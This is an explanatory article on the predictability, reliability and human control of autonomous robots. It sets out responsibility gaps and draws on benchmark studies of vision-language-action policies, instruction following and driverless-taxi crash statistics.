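# Predictability and Reliability of Autonomous Robots: Operator Control and Accountability

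## What do predictability, reliability, control and accountability mean for a robot?

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses physical actions without a person directing each one. Examples include warehouse arms, humanoids, driverless cars, drones and some weapons. Much of the engineering, law and philosophy about these robots concerns how far people can control a robot whose behaviour varies, and who is accountable for the harm when it does something nobody asked it to do.

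A warehouse worker tells a robot arm to pick the blue box from a bin that holds one blue box and one red. On most runs the arm picks the blue box, but on a few, with the same words and what looks like the same bin, it picks the red one and drops it on the outgoing belt. The worker is the *operator*, the person who gives a robot its task or supervises it in use, as distinct from its maker, its owner or the company that runs the fleet. The arm's *policy* is the function, usually a trained neural network, that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Suppose the red box holds drain cleaner, and it burns a customer who ordered soap. The operator gave a clear instruction, and the engineers never programmed the arm to prefer red. Neither could have predicted that this run would go wrong, but the customer can still fairly expect an answer from someone.

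### Determinism, consistency, reliability, predictability

People use several words almost interchangeably for what such an arm lacks. A robot is *deterministic* if it gives the same output whenever its complete input and internal state are the same. Its *consistency* is how similarly it behaves across repeated runs under the same conditions. Its *reliability* is the probability that it does its task as required, under stated conditions and for a stated time. The ATIS telecommunications glossary defines *system reliability* in nearly the same words and counts hardware, firmware and software together. *Predictability* is how well a given person or model can say in advance what the robot will do, including when it will fail. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, reduce it to the question "what will an AI system do?" and count wrong outcomes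 as well as right ones.

The Montreal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI, conflates reliability with predictability, stating that the more reliable a system is, the more predictable its behaviour. This is often true, but it has too many exceptions to be a good definition.

Even if the arm were deterministic, nobody could predict what it would do. Many robot policies are *stochastic*, meaning that they draw their actions at random from a probability distribution. Suppose engineers remove all randomness from the arm, so that the same pixels always produce the same grip. The camera still never captures exactly the same pixels twice. If a box sits two millimetres further left or a lamp flickers, the network's output may flip from blue to red. An engineer with a copy of the network could compute that output exactly, but only once the camera frame exists, an instant before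 the gripper moves.

A different arm has a 2% probability of taking the red box on every pick, so its failure rate is known but no one can predict which pick will fail. A third has its colour labels swapped and always takes the red box. It is perfectly consistent but has zero reliability, and after a morning's work the operator can predict it completely and even get blue boxes by asking for red. A fourth always delivers the blue box but varies its route, sometimes reaching over the red box and sometimes pushing it aside. The customer won't notice the difference, but the arm's swinging elbow can injure a colleague standing next to the bin, even on a run that counts as a success.

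Reliability is also meaningful only for a particular task and user. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that we should ask whether a system is reliable for a given task in a particular person's hands, not whether it is reliable as such. Likewise, the arm's record with an operator who always names the box by colour is little evidence of how reliable it will be with an operator who says "the other one".

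### Putting numbers on it

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Princeton University, turns distinctions like these into measurements. It draws four dimensions of reliability from safety practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control, and defines twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. The group tested no robots, only software agents, which are language models that search the web, handle files or change airline bookings.

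| Dimension | Question | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the system behave the same way on identical runs? | Whether the outcome repeats, whether the mix of actions repeats, whether their order repeats, and how much cost and time vary |
| Robustness | Does performance hold up when conditions shift? | The share of normal accuracy that survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
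| Predictability | Can the system recognise when it is likely to fail? | Calibration (tasks with 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time), discrimination (successes should get higher confidence than failures), and the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How bad are the failures? | How often the agent breaks a stated constraint, and how severe the breaches are |

The scheme measures outcome consistency separately from success. The researchers ran each task five times and calculated the share of successes, p. The task's consistency score is (2p − 1)². Five successes or five failures give a score of 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An earlier version of the formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, but the group corrected it for the final paper, as Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains.

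Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, one with 165 general-assistant tasks and the other with 26 customer-service tasks that remained after faulty ones were removed. Their main finding was that accuracy climbed steadily over those two years while overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the open-ended tasks. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80.0% for the strongest, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The weakest agent fails consistently, like the arm with the swapped labels, and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, whereas another agent that is right about half the time scores 0.55.

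The headline needs some care because the overall score is a plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and robustness already lies between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent. A third of the score therefore had little room to rise. The score excludes safety, since an average would hide rare disasters. A percentage of tasks solved is also not on the same scale as a composite index. The separate metrics are better evidence. Outcome consistency remains modest even in models that can do the tasks, and smaller models often equal or beat larger ones on it, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving the same problem. Calibration has improved noticeably, but discrimination has not improved on the open-ended tasks and has worsened in some recent models. An agent can therefore estimate quite well that it will fail a quarter of its tasks but be poor at predicting which ones.

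It is uncertain how much of this applies to robots. "Predictability" in the Princeton scheme means the agent's own confidence, which is narrower than what a person can foresee. The researchers also asked for that confidence after the agent had finished, whereas the operator of a warehouse arm needs a warning before the gripper closes. The classical definition of reliability assumes an agreed definition of failure, a known range of demands and fixed operating conditions, and Rabanser and colleagues concede that language-model agents lack all three. Some physical machines may have an advantage here, since an arm bolted down in front of one bin comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, though a humanoid in a home does not. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, adds recoverability and governability to the list for any system that acts on the outside world.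 Both matter for robots because running a task again does not undo physical damage, such as that from a dropped box.

### One action, many actions, and the place where they happen

If the errors of the arm that errs on exactly 2% of picks are independent, we can forecast about how many errors it will make in a large batch, but not which picks will be wrong. A batch of 10,000 picks will produce about 200 wrong boxes, and in roughly 95 batches out of 100 the count will fall between 172 and 228. The warehouse owner can use that forecast to estimate the cost of returns, staff the complaints desk or decide whether to buy the arm. For the next pick, the best prediction is that the arm will choose the right box, and that prediction will be wrong one time in fifty. An error rate may be enough for the owner, but a worker about to put a hand in the bin needs to know what the gripper will do now.

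Failure rates also matter when assigning blame. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of studies by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describe a paradox of "known unknowns". It may be impossible to hold people responsible for a technical failure that they could not specifically have anticipated. Yet all autonomous systems fail at some point, and anyone who knows that has grounds to expect some harm eventually. The paradox looks much less strange once we distinguish foreseeing a particular failure from foreseeing how often failures occur, since the person could do the second without being able to do the first.

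A robot's success rate describes its performance under the conditions in which it was measured. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study of military AI, separates technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability is whether the machine will perform in use as it did in testing. Operational predictability is whether people can anticipate its individual actions in the place where it works. A warehouse arm may match its laboratory record and still surprise its operator when a crushed carton blocks the bin or a colleague in a red sleeve leans across. Improving the arm cannot remove such surprises entirely, since people use autonomous machines partly to deal with situations they have not worked out beforehand. NATO includes this unpredictability in its definitions, which *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* collects. An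 automated system follows set rules to a predictable outcome, while an autonomous one follows a course of action that is "potentially unpredictable".

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop on building and verifying such systems, describes a robotic arm for catching debris in orbit, with 20 written requirements. Some of the requirements appeared to be met in simulation, but tests on a physical rig then showed where the hardware fell short of them. Spazian and colleagues add that how well an operator can anticipate a system depends on the environment and on the operator's own ability to understand the system. Predictability therefore depends on the robot, its environment and its operator together, so a manufacturer cannot specify it for the robot alone.

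### Control, and four ways of being responsible

*Control* is an operator's ability to make a robot do what they intend and to stop it from doing anything else. An operator can have one of these abilities without the other. For example, a worker with a good emergency stop can prevent a robot arm from doing harm but still be unable to make it fetch the box they want.

Engineers usually understand control as a causal link between a command and the machine's response. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) contrasts this with a philosophical account that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). On their account, a system is under meaningful human control when it meets two conditions, neither of which requires a person to operate it directly. Its behaviour must *track* the reasons and intentions of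 the people in charge, changing as those reasons change. People must also be able to *trace* its actions to at least one person who understands what the machine can and cannot do and knows that others will attribute its behaviour to them. By that standard, the warehouse arm does poorly on the runs that go wrong, because the operator's reason for wanting the blue box did not affect where the gripper went.

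"Responsibility" covers at least four relations, and the burned customer could invoke any of them:

- *Causal responsibility* means having contributed to the outcome. The arm has it, and so may a flickering lamp.
- *Moral responsibility* means deserving blame or praise. On most accounts it requires some control over what happened, and either knowledge of the risk or a fair chance of having had it.
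- *Accountability* is the duty to explain oneself to someone entitled to judge the explanation and impose consequences. The states that discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations have agreed that people cannot transfer it to machines.
- *Legal liability* is a duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment, and it can exist without any moral fault. A court might make the warehouse company pay even if everyone there had behaved impeccably.

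### The thesis

A common argument holds that control requires predictability and that accountability requires control. An operator who cannot predict what a robot arm will do is not really controlling it, and it seems unfair to hold people accountable for what they could not control. If both claims are true, every gain in autonomy that reduces predictability also removes someone who could be held accountable for the result. Philosophers call the resulting case, in which someone should answer for a harm but nobody qualifies, a *responsibility gap*.

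Several papers support the thesis. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that predictability is crucial for control and liability, and that developers should put it ahead of performance. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) reports a consensus in the defence debate that meaningful control requires predictable and reliable technology. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the weapons campaign group Article 36, describes opacity as a barrier to predicting outcomes and to accountability for them. *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* (2025) says that the law of war developed on the assumption that commanders understood their weapons well enough to answer for misuse.

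The step from prediction to control leaves open what the operator has to predict. An operator who cannot predict which box the arm will take still controls what leaves the building if a scanner at the end of the belt rejects every red box. The step from control to accountability leaves open when the control has to exist. An owner who chose to install an arm with a known error rate had full control over that choice. Spazian and colleagues also raise the possibility that unpredictability could increase responsibility. If the rules require people to understand and anticipate a complex system, those people may carry a heavier burden of responsibility than the users of a conventional weapon.

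It also matters who can predict the robot's behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits well but assume that the commanders will take the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that duty but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. The programmers know enough to foresee a failure but do not expect to answer for it, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still find a responsibility gap.

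## Why does the same robot succeed on one run and fail on the next?

Two runs that look identical to an operator always differ in some way, whether in the camera image, the timing, the random numbers the software draws or the exact position of the box. Most of these differences have no effect, but a few decide whether the run succeeds, usually because a later stage magnifies them. Following one pick from the camera to the gripper shows where that can happen.

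### From the camera to the action

Many current robot arms and humanoids run a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs motor actions. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. One network turns the images and an instruction such as "pick up the blue box" into a long list of numbers. A second network, the *action expert*, combines that list with the robot's joint angles and produces a *chunk*, a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, then takes new images and repeats the process.

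Variation enters before any of this computing starts, because no two camera frames are exactly alike. Timing adds more variation, because the image is already old when the arm starts to move and gets older as the chunk runs. *Foresight* (2026), a study of failure detection, describes tests in which a Franka arm carried out 45 control steps for each call to its policy and a smaller arm carried out 100. If the box slides during those steps, the arm keeps reaching for where the box was. The delay can also vary. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper by the company Tommoro Robotics about its own VLA, warns that large models that rely on a network connection add delay and make reactions less predictable.

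### How an action starts as random noise

The most deliberate source of variation is inside the action expert. Human demonstrators often solve the same task in several ways. If half steer the gripper left of an obstacle and half steer it right, a network that learns the average of their movements will steer into the obstacle. *Diffusion* and *flow-matching* models avoid this by learning to turn random noise into one plausible action or another.

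To train a flow-matching model, engineers take a demonstrated chunk *a* and some random noise *ε* of the same shape, and blend them:

x = τε + (1 − τ)a

τ runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (the pure action). The network receives the blend x, the value of τ, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict ε − a, the direction from the action to the noise. Many combinations of action and noise could have produced the same blend, so the network's best prediction is the average direction over all of them.

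In use, the software works backwards from τ = 1, with x set to fresh noise. At each step, it gets a direction v from the network and moves x a small distance against v. If there are ten steps, each one changes x to x − 0.1v and lowers τ by 0.1. When τ reaches 0, the software sends x to the motors as the finished chunk.

A toy case shows how much the starting draw can matter. The whole action is a single number, −1 for passing left of the obstacle and +1 for passing right, and the network is trained on equal numbers of demonstrations of each. With perfect training, a starting draw of 0.30 first drifts towards 0, the useless average of the two actions. It reaches 0.21 after four steps, then rises to 1.00 after ten. A draw of 0.01 also ends at +1, but a draw of −0.01 ends at −1.

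Both outcomes are fine in that example. When the scene and the instruction clearly favour one action, nearly every draw should end close to it. The draw becomes dangerous when the network treats a wrong action as plausible, for instance because the two boxes overlap in the image. Speeding up the process does not remove the randomness. Tommoro trained a second network that takes two steps instead of ten or more, but it still starts from noise.

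### From the action to the world

Motors do not carry out a chunk exactly. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, list the sources of error in a cheap tabletop arm: actuator noise, play in the joints, control delay, jitter, limited repeatability and imperfect calibration between what the camera shows and where the arm goes. They add that small errors build up most in long tasks and tasks with a lot of contact.

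Contact matters so much because it can turn a small error into a different situation. In free space, a gripper that is two millimetres off course has only a small position error. If its fingers are closing on the edge of a box, the same error can determine whether the box comes up or tips over. If it tips, the next camera frame shows a box lying on its side, which leads to a different chunk and perhaps to a movement that no demonstrator made from that position.

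The surroundings also change between runs, partly because each task the robot finishes leaves objects in slightly different places. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that everyday environments are so open-ended that a deployed policy will eventually reach a situation it handles badly, however large and varied its training data.

Finally, the manufacturer may replace the policy. Yang and colleagues tested a modified version of Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5, a VLA, at successive stages of training. When moving an object from a counter to a microwave, it succeeded 76% of the time after 35 passes through the training data but only 40% after 50. When moving an object from the counter to a cabinet, it didn't reach its best success rate, 65.3%, until pass 50. A software update can therefore make a robot better at one task and worse at another, and an operator who has learned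 where the old version fails may have to relearn this for the new one.

### Ten repeats of one experiment

Yang and colleagues also isolated the effect of the random starting noise. They used one simulated kitchen task, taking an object from a cabinet and putting it on the counter, in five fixed scenes. Only the noise that GR00T-N1.5 drew for its actions changed from run to run. They tested two *checkpoints* (saved versions of the network), one after 20 passes through the training data and one after 80, and repeated each whole experiment ten times.

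If each run succeeded independently with probability p, the success rate over n runs would have a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of √(p(1 − p)/n). The last column of the table gives this value for comparison with the measured standard deviation.

| Checkpoint | Runs per repeat | Average success | Lowest and highest of ten repeats | Standard deviation, in points | Coin-flip prediction, in points |
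|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes | 50 | 38.2% | 34% to 42% | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 20 passes | 500 | 38.4% | 37% to 39.6% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 80 passes | 50 | 20.6% | 12% to 28% | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 80 passes | 500 | 21.2% | 19.6% to 22.6% | 1.0 | 1.8 |

With 10 trials per scene, which is typical of published work, a paper could have reported the later checkpoint's success rate as 12% or 28%. Yang and colleagues rightly warn that many papers claim progress on smaller differences than that. But they also conclude that more trials cannot fully control the randomness, and their own numbers don't really support this. The spread shrinks as the trials increase, roughly as ordinary sampling error should, and in every row it is smaller than coin flips would produce. More trials do make the average more precise, but it takes about 3,000 runs of each model to put a gap between 20% and 22% outside the usual 95%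 margin.

The earlier checkpoint's results vary far less than coin flips would, probably because the robot nearly always succeeded in two of the five scenes and nearly always failed in the other three. We would then expect its best result out of ten repeats to stay near 40%, and it was exactly 40% at 20, 30, 40 and 50 trials per scene. A success probability of 95% in two scenes and zero in the rest also gives an average of 38% and a standard deviation of 1.9 points over 50 runs, close to the measured 2.2. If this is right, "38% reliable" describes the robot poorly, because that checkpoint's success depended mostly on the scene and little on the random draw.

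### What a fixed seed achieves

Software generates random numbers from a starting value called the *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Yang and colleagues fixed the seed and made the action noise deterministic for their main comparisons, so that every model faced the same test.

This is good practice in testing because it lets an engineer replay a failed simulation exactly and compare two models run by run. Yang and colleagues make this comparison with McNemar's test, which counts only the runs where one model succeeds and the other fails. Suppose two models each attempt the same 75 runs, and model A alone succeeds on 12 while model B alone succeeds on 4. Even if the models were equally good, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 8% of the time.

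Fixing the seed selects one of the possible draws but does not make the robot more capable. Yang and colleagues point out that the choice of seed can change the score. On a physical arm or in a new scene, the network receives different images, so the action can change even with the same seed. A seed that succeeds in five out of five test scenes may therefore fail in a sixth.

### Several disturbances at once

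Tests usually change one thing at a time, such as the lighting or the camera angle, but in a real workplace several things can change together. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, examined whether the single tests predict the combined result. They ran six VLAs in simulation on 400 combinations of task and starting position, with six disturbances: a moved camera, altered lighting, a shifted starting pose for the arm, degraded images, inaccurate motors and a reworded instruction with the same meaning. Each VLA attempted every combination under each disturbance alone and then under all six together, at three levels of severity. At the highest level, the motor disturbance alone moved the gripper about 40 millimetres off its path. Including the undisturbed runs, the study totalled 62,400 attempts.

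Four of the six policies succeeded on more than 93% of undisturbed runs. Disturbances affected them very unevenly. UniVLA still succeeded on 88.8% of runs under the most severe lighting changes, but on only 3.8% under the most severe camera changes.

Sawada and Kasahara counted two kinds of outcome that testing each disturbance separately would not predict. In an *emergent failure*, the policy copes with each of six disturbances alone but fails when all six are present. In a *compensated success*, it fails under at least one disturbance alone but succeeds under all six, perhaps because two errors cancel. At middle severity, OpenVLA-OFT had emergent failures in 13.5% of cases and compensated successes in 13.75%, so its overall success rate barely changed even though more than a quarter of the individual outcomes did. The largest share of changed outcomes was 34.5%, for VLA-JEPA at middle severity.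 At mild severity, three quarters of VLA-JEPA's failures under the combined disturbances were in cases it had passed in all six single tests.

Luck could account for some of this, because three of the six policies draw random noise and each attempted a case only once per condition. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the disturbed runs for those three with a new seed, and the rates of both surprises moved by less than three points. However, luck alone would also give stable rates. If a policy had the same, independent chance of success in all seven runs of a case, it would pass the six single tests and then fail the combined one in at most 5.7% of cases. Physical Intelligence's VLA π0.5 did so in 20.25% of cases at middle severity and in 18.5% on the repeat, so the combination itself must be causing most of those failures. Luck can produce compensated successes much more often, since a policy that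 succeeds on a random 95% of runs would show them in about 25% of cases. The stronger evidence that luck doesn't explain them all is OpenVLA-OFT, which draws no random noise when it chooses actions and still had them in 13.75% of cases.

The study took place entirely in simulation, and it cannot identify which pairs or triples of disturbances cause failures. But it does show that watching a robot handle disturbances one at a time is a poor way to learn to predict it. A worker who has seen the arm cope with dim light one day and a bumped camera the next can't assume it will cope with both at once.

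### 320 trials on a cheap arm

Physical tests usually have fewer trials, because someone has to reset the objects after each one. Yu and Qiu tested four policies on the SO-101, an open-source tabletop arm, running each policy 20 times on each of four tasks. π0.5, Wall-X and the compact SmolVLA are VLAs. The fourth policy, ACT, imitates demonstrations without pretraining on images and language. All four trained on 100 human demonstrations per task, recorded on the same arm.

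| Policy | Move a pen | Sort blocks by colour | Pack snacks in a box | Put a pen in a holder | Average | Recoveries after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 75% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 33.75% | 2 of 31 |
| SmolVLA | 70% | 5% | 10% | 45% | 32.5% | 1 of 31 |
| Wall-X | 95% | 0% | 30% | 80% | 51.25% | 8 of 39 |
| π0.5 | 95% | 10% | 55% | 65% | 56.25% | 8 of 26 |

The same arm and the same policy can thus be nearly dependable at moving a pen and nearly useless at sorting blocks. (Whether a robot that sorts badly has failed to grasp or failed to obey is a separate matter.)

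Yu and Qiu conclude that unstable execution is the main cause of failure, but their figures show only which problems were present and cannot rank them as causes. They describe giving each failed trial a single label for its main cause, yet the labels in their results overlap. All 39 of Wall-X's failures, for example, are counted both as unstable grasps and as loops of repeated movement. Unstable grasps occurred in more than 90% of every policy's failures. The policies differed more in how often they continued as if a step had succeeded when it had not, for example by making the movements to transport a pen they had failed to pick up. This occurred in 98% of ACT's failures and 46% of π0.5's.

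The last column of the table may matter most for explaining why runs diverge. A robot can make the same slip in two runs and still succeed in one of them because it tries again. Even the best policy in the table recovered from fewer than a third of its errors.

### How much twenty trials can tell

Engineers often test a robot over only 20 trials, so luck can change the measured success rate a lot. A robot that succeeds in 18 of 20 trials has a measured success rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70% to 97%, so its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%. (If engineers repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.) On Yu and Qiu's pen-holder task, Wall-X beat π0.5 by 16 successes to 13, but the intervals are 58% to 92% and 43% to 82%, so the order could easily reverse in another test.

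Sometimes the ranking of two policies reverses for reasons other than luck. π0.5 did far better than SmolVLA on the SO-101. In *Foresight*, on a different arm and a task of arranging objects, SmolVLA succeeded on 65% of 40 attempts and π0.5 on 22%, and the uncertainty intervals for these rates do not overlap. Something about the arm, the task or the training must have favoured a different policy, so a buyer who had read only one of these studies would have picked the worse policy for the other laboratory. *Foresight* also reports that GR00T-N1.5 succeeded on 48% of 44 attempts at picking up three toys with a physical Franka arm.

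Long tasks fail more often because each step adds another chance of error. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step task without an error only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). To complete the whole task 99% of the time, it needs to get each step right about 99.95% of the time, or make about one error in 2,000 steps.

That calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any error ruins the task. If the robot recovered from 31% of its errors, the rate Yu and Qiu measured for π0.5, the 82% would rise to about 87%. Errors that make later errors more likely would lower that figure, and tests with a careful reset before each attempt cannot detect them.

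### An hour without a reset

The *Habilis-β* paper argues that a single attempt from a tidy starting position is a poor measure of how a robot will perform over a working day, in which each task begins wherever the last one ended. In Tommoro's early experiments, policies with high single-attempt scores got worse quickly when they had to repeat the task. The company therefore ran a real humanoid on a logistics job for an hour at a time and counted an intervention whenever the robot ran out of time on a task or a person had to stop it.

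Habilis-β completed 124 tasks in the hour and ran for an average of 137.4 seconds between interventions. π0.5 completed 19 tasks and averaged 46.1 seconds. The success rate was 82.7% for Habilis-β and 19.6% for π0.5.

Tommoro built the winning model, chose the job and ran the test. It also gave its own model extra training on unstructured practice data, while π0.5 had only about ten hours of recordings of the task. These advantages may have inflated its lead, which was much smaller in simulation, at 39.2 seconds between interventions against 30.5. The absolute figure is more informative, because the company had an incentive to make it look good. The winning model needed about 26 interventions an hour, or one every two minutes and 17 seconds, so the person supervising the humanoid cannot leave it alone for more than a few minutes.

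### Proving that a failure is rare

Showing that a robot almost never causes serious harm takes far more evidence than showing that it usually works. If a robot's true failure rate is f, the chance that it completes n runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for f gives approximately 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. Twenty runs without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%. To show with 95% confidence that an arm injures someone in fewer than one pick in a million, the owner would need about three million picks without an injury.

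Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal failure before its developers could say with 95% confidence that it was at least that safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that developers could not prove safety in advance by test driving alone.

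Ten years later, one company has nearly reached the smallest of those distances, though with paying passengers rather than in tests. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
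|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The top row is based on only about 3 crashes, while the human benchmark predicts about 58. Counts that small are uncertain, but even 9 crashes would be far below the benchmark. Waymo says it still has too few miles to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately.

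Waymo calculated these figures itself, although it publishes the underlying data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made an independent comparison for 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other driverless fleet, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

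This is the best evidence available in 2026 that an autonomous robot can be reliable over long periods in a complicated environment, but it measures something different from the trials on robot arms. A taxi that stops and contacts a remote employee for help has not crashed, but Tommoro would have counted a similar episode as an intervention. The crash data do not show how often Waymo's cars need such help. We also can't determine from a crash rate what level of risk is acceptable, or who should decide it.

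The mileage argument also depends on the car staying the same. Waymo changes its software and hardware, and its published rates combine miles from nearly all releases, because separating them would leave too few crashes to compare. Newer releases make up a growing share of the total, and Waymo checks each one against its own safety criteria before putting it on the road. Still, most of the 271 million miles were driven by earlier releases, and the one driving today has a much shorter record.

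## Does a robot that completes its task follow its instructions?

*Instruction following* means that a robot's behaviour changes as it should when the instruction changes and the scene stays the same, so a test with only one instruction per scene can't measure it. Suppose every demonstration used to train the warehouse arm shows the same bin, containing a blue box and a red box, with the instruction "pick the blue box". The trained arm succeeds on 95% of its runs. An arm that had learned only to reach for blue whenever it sees that bin would get the same score. Asking for the red box would show whether the arm follows instructions or just reaches for blue.

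Many published success rates come from tests of that sort. LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, is the most widely used benchmark for VLAs. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects and goals as its training tasks, and differ only by small shifts in where the objects start.

Trials on physical arms can have the same weakness. Yu and Qiu found in preliminary experiments that a policy can complete a task meant to test colours or spatial relations without having learned either. In their main tests, ACT, which takes no instruction, moved the pen about as well as SmolVLA, which does. The policies scored very low at sorting blocks, but the results don't show whether they chose the wrong block or fumbled the right one, because both counted as failures.

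### Why training makes the words look useless

*APT* (2026) gives a short derivation of the problem. Call the image v, the instruction ℓ and the action a. The entropy H(ℓ | v) measures how uncertain we remain about the instruction after seeing the image. The most that the words can add to a prediction of the action is then

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

If the instruction is "blue" in 99% of the demonstrations with our bin and "red" in 1%, H(ℓ | v) is about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. A policy that never uses the instruction therefore does at most 0.08 bits worse per example in training. It is also simpler, and *APT* argues that this is why training tends towards it.

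Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, checked this by training a policy on images alone and comparing it with one that also received the instructions:

| LIBERO task group | Images and instructions | Images only |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three groups, each scene goes with one task, so the image is nearly enough. In the Goal group, ten tasks share a scene, and the image-only policy does about as well as guessing. The 97.4% in the same row shows that a VLA can learn to use the words when its training data require it.

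### Changing the words and keeping the scene

When Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction to pick up a bottle of salad dressing with "fdsgfdsgsd", the simulated arm still picked up the bottle, with almost the same movement. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on the empty spot where the bottle usually stands. These are single examples without rates, but *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test over whole groups of tasks. With a blank instruction, the policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often as before on the Object group, and its success fell significantly only on long tasks. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success dropped nearly to zero, and the arm still tended to carry out the original task.

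A good score on reworded instructions doesn't by itself show that a policy understands them, because rewording can't confuse a policy that ignores the words. Of the seven disturbances that Fei and colleagues tried, rewording caused the second smallest drop in performance, 25.3 percentage points on average. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.86% on the same test for a newer model, ABot-M0, and rightly warns that the benchmark does not demonstrate understanding of all language variations.

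A more informative test is to ask the robot for a different task that it could do in the same scene. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 50 such tasks, called LIBERO-CF, for *When Vision Overrides Language*. They recorded separately whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether the robot finished the task. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of runs and finished the task in 13.2%. In 60.9% of runs, it instead completed the task it had been trained on. When they removed the object used in the trained task from one group of scenes, the average success rate of three policies doubled from 20% to 40%. The familiar object was evidently drawing the arm away from the requested one.

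*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) tested changes to different parts of an instruction separately. The robot model π0.5 succeeded on 93.8% of the LIBERO benchmark's original tasks and on 21.4% of 59 new tasks in the same layouts. Its success rate was 29.3% when the new instruction named a different object to pick up, and it failed all 260 attempts when the instruction named a different place to put the object.

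### Four policies and the wrong object

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extended this test to physical robots and to *world-action models*, policies that learn to predict how a scene will develop as well as how to move. Each scene had several objects within reach. The researchers kept the objects and the robot's starting position fixed and changed only the object named in the instruction "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". They recorded which object the robot went for and whether it completed the task with that object.

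| Setting | Policy | Went for requested object | Completed with requested object | Went for original object | Completed with original object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM (world-action) | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA (world-action) | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
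| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

On real robots, π0.5 picked up the original object in 74.2% of trials and the requested one in 5.8%, while GR00T N1.7 did so in 90.8% and 3.3%. A lack of skill doesn't explain the simulated results, since the training data included every object the researchers asked for. In the rare simulated runs where π0.5 went for the requested object, it nearly always completed the task.

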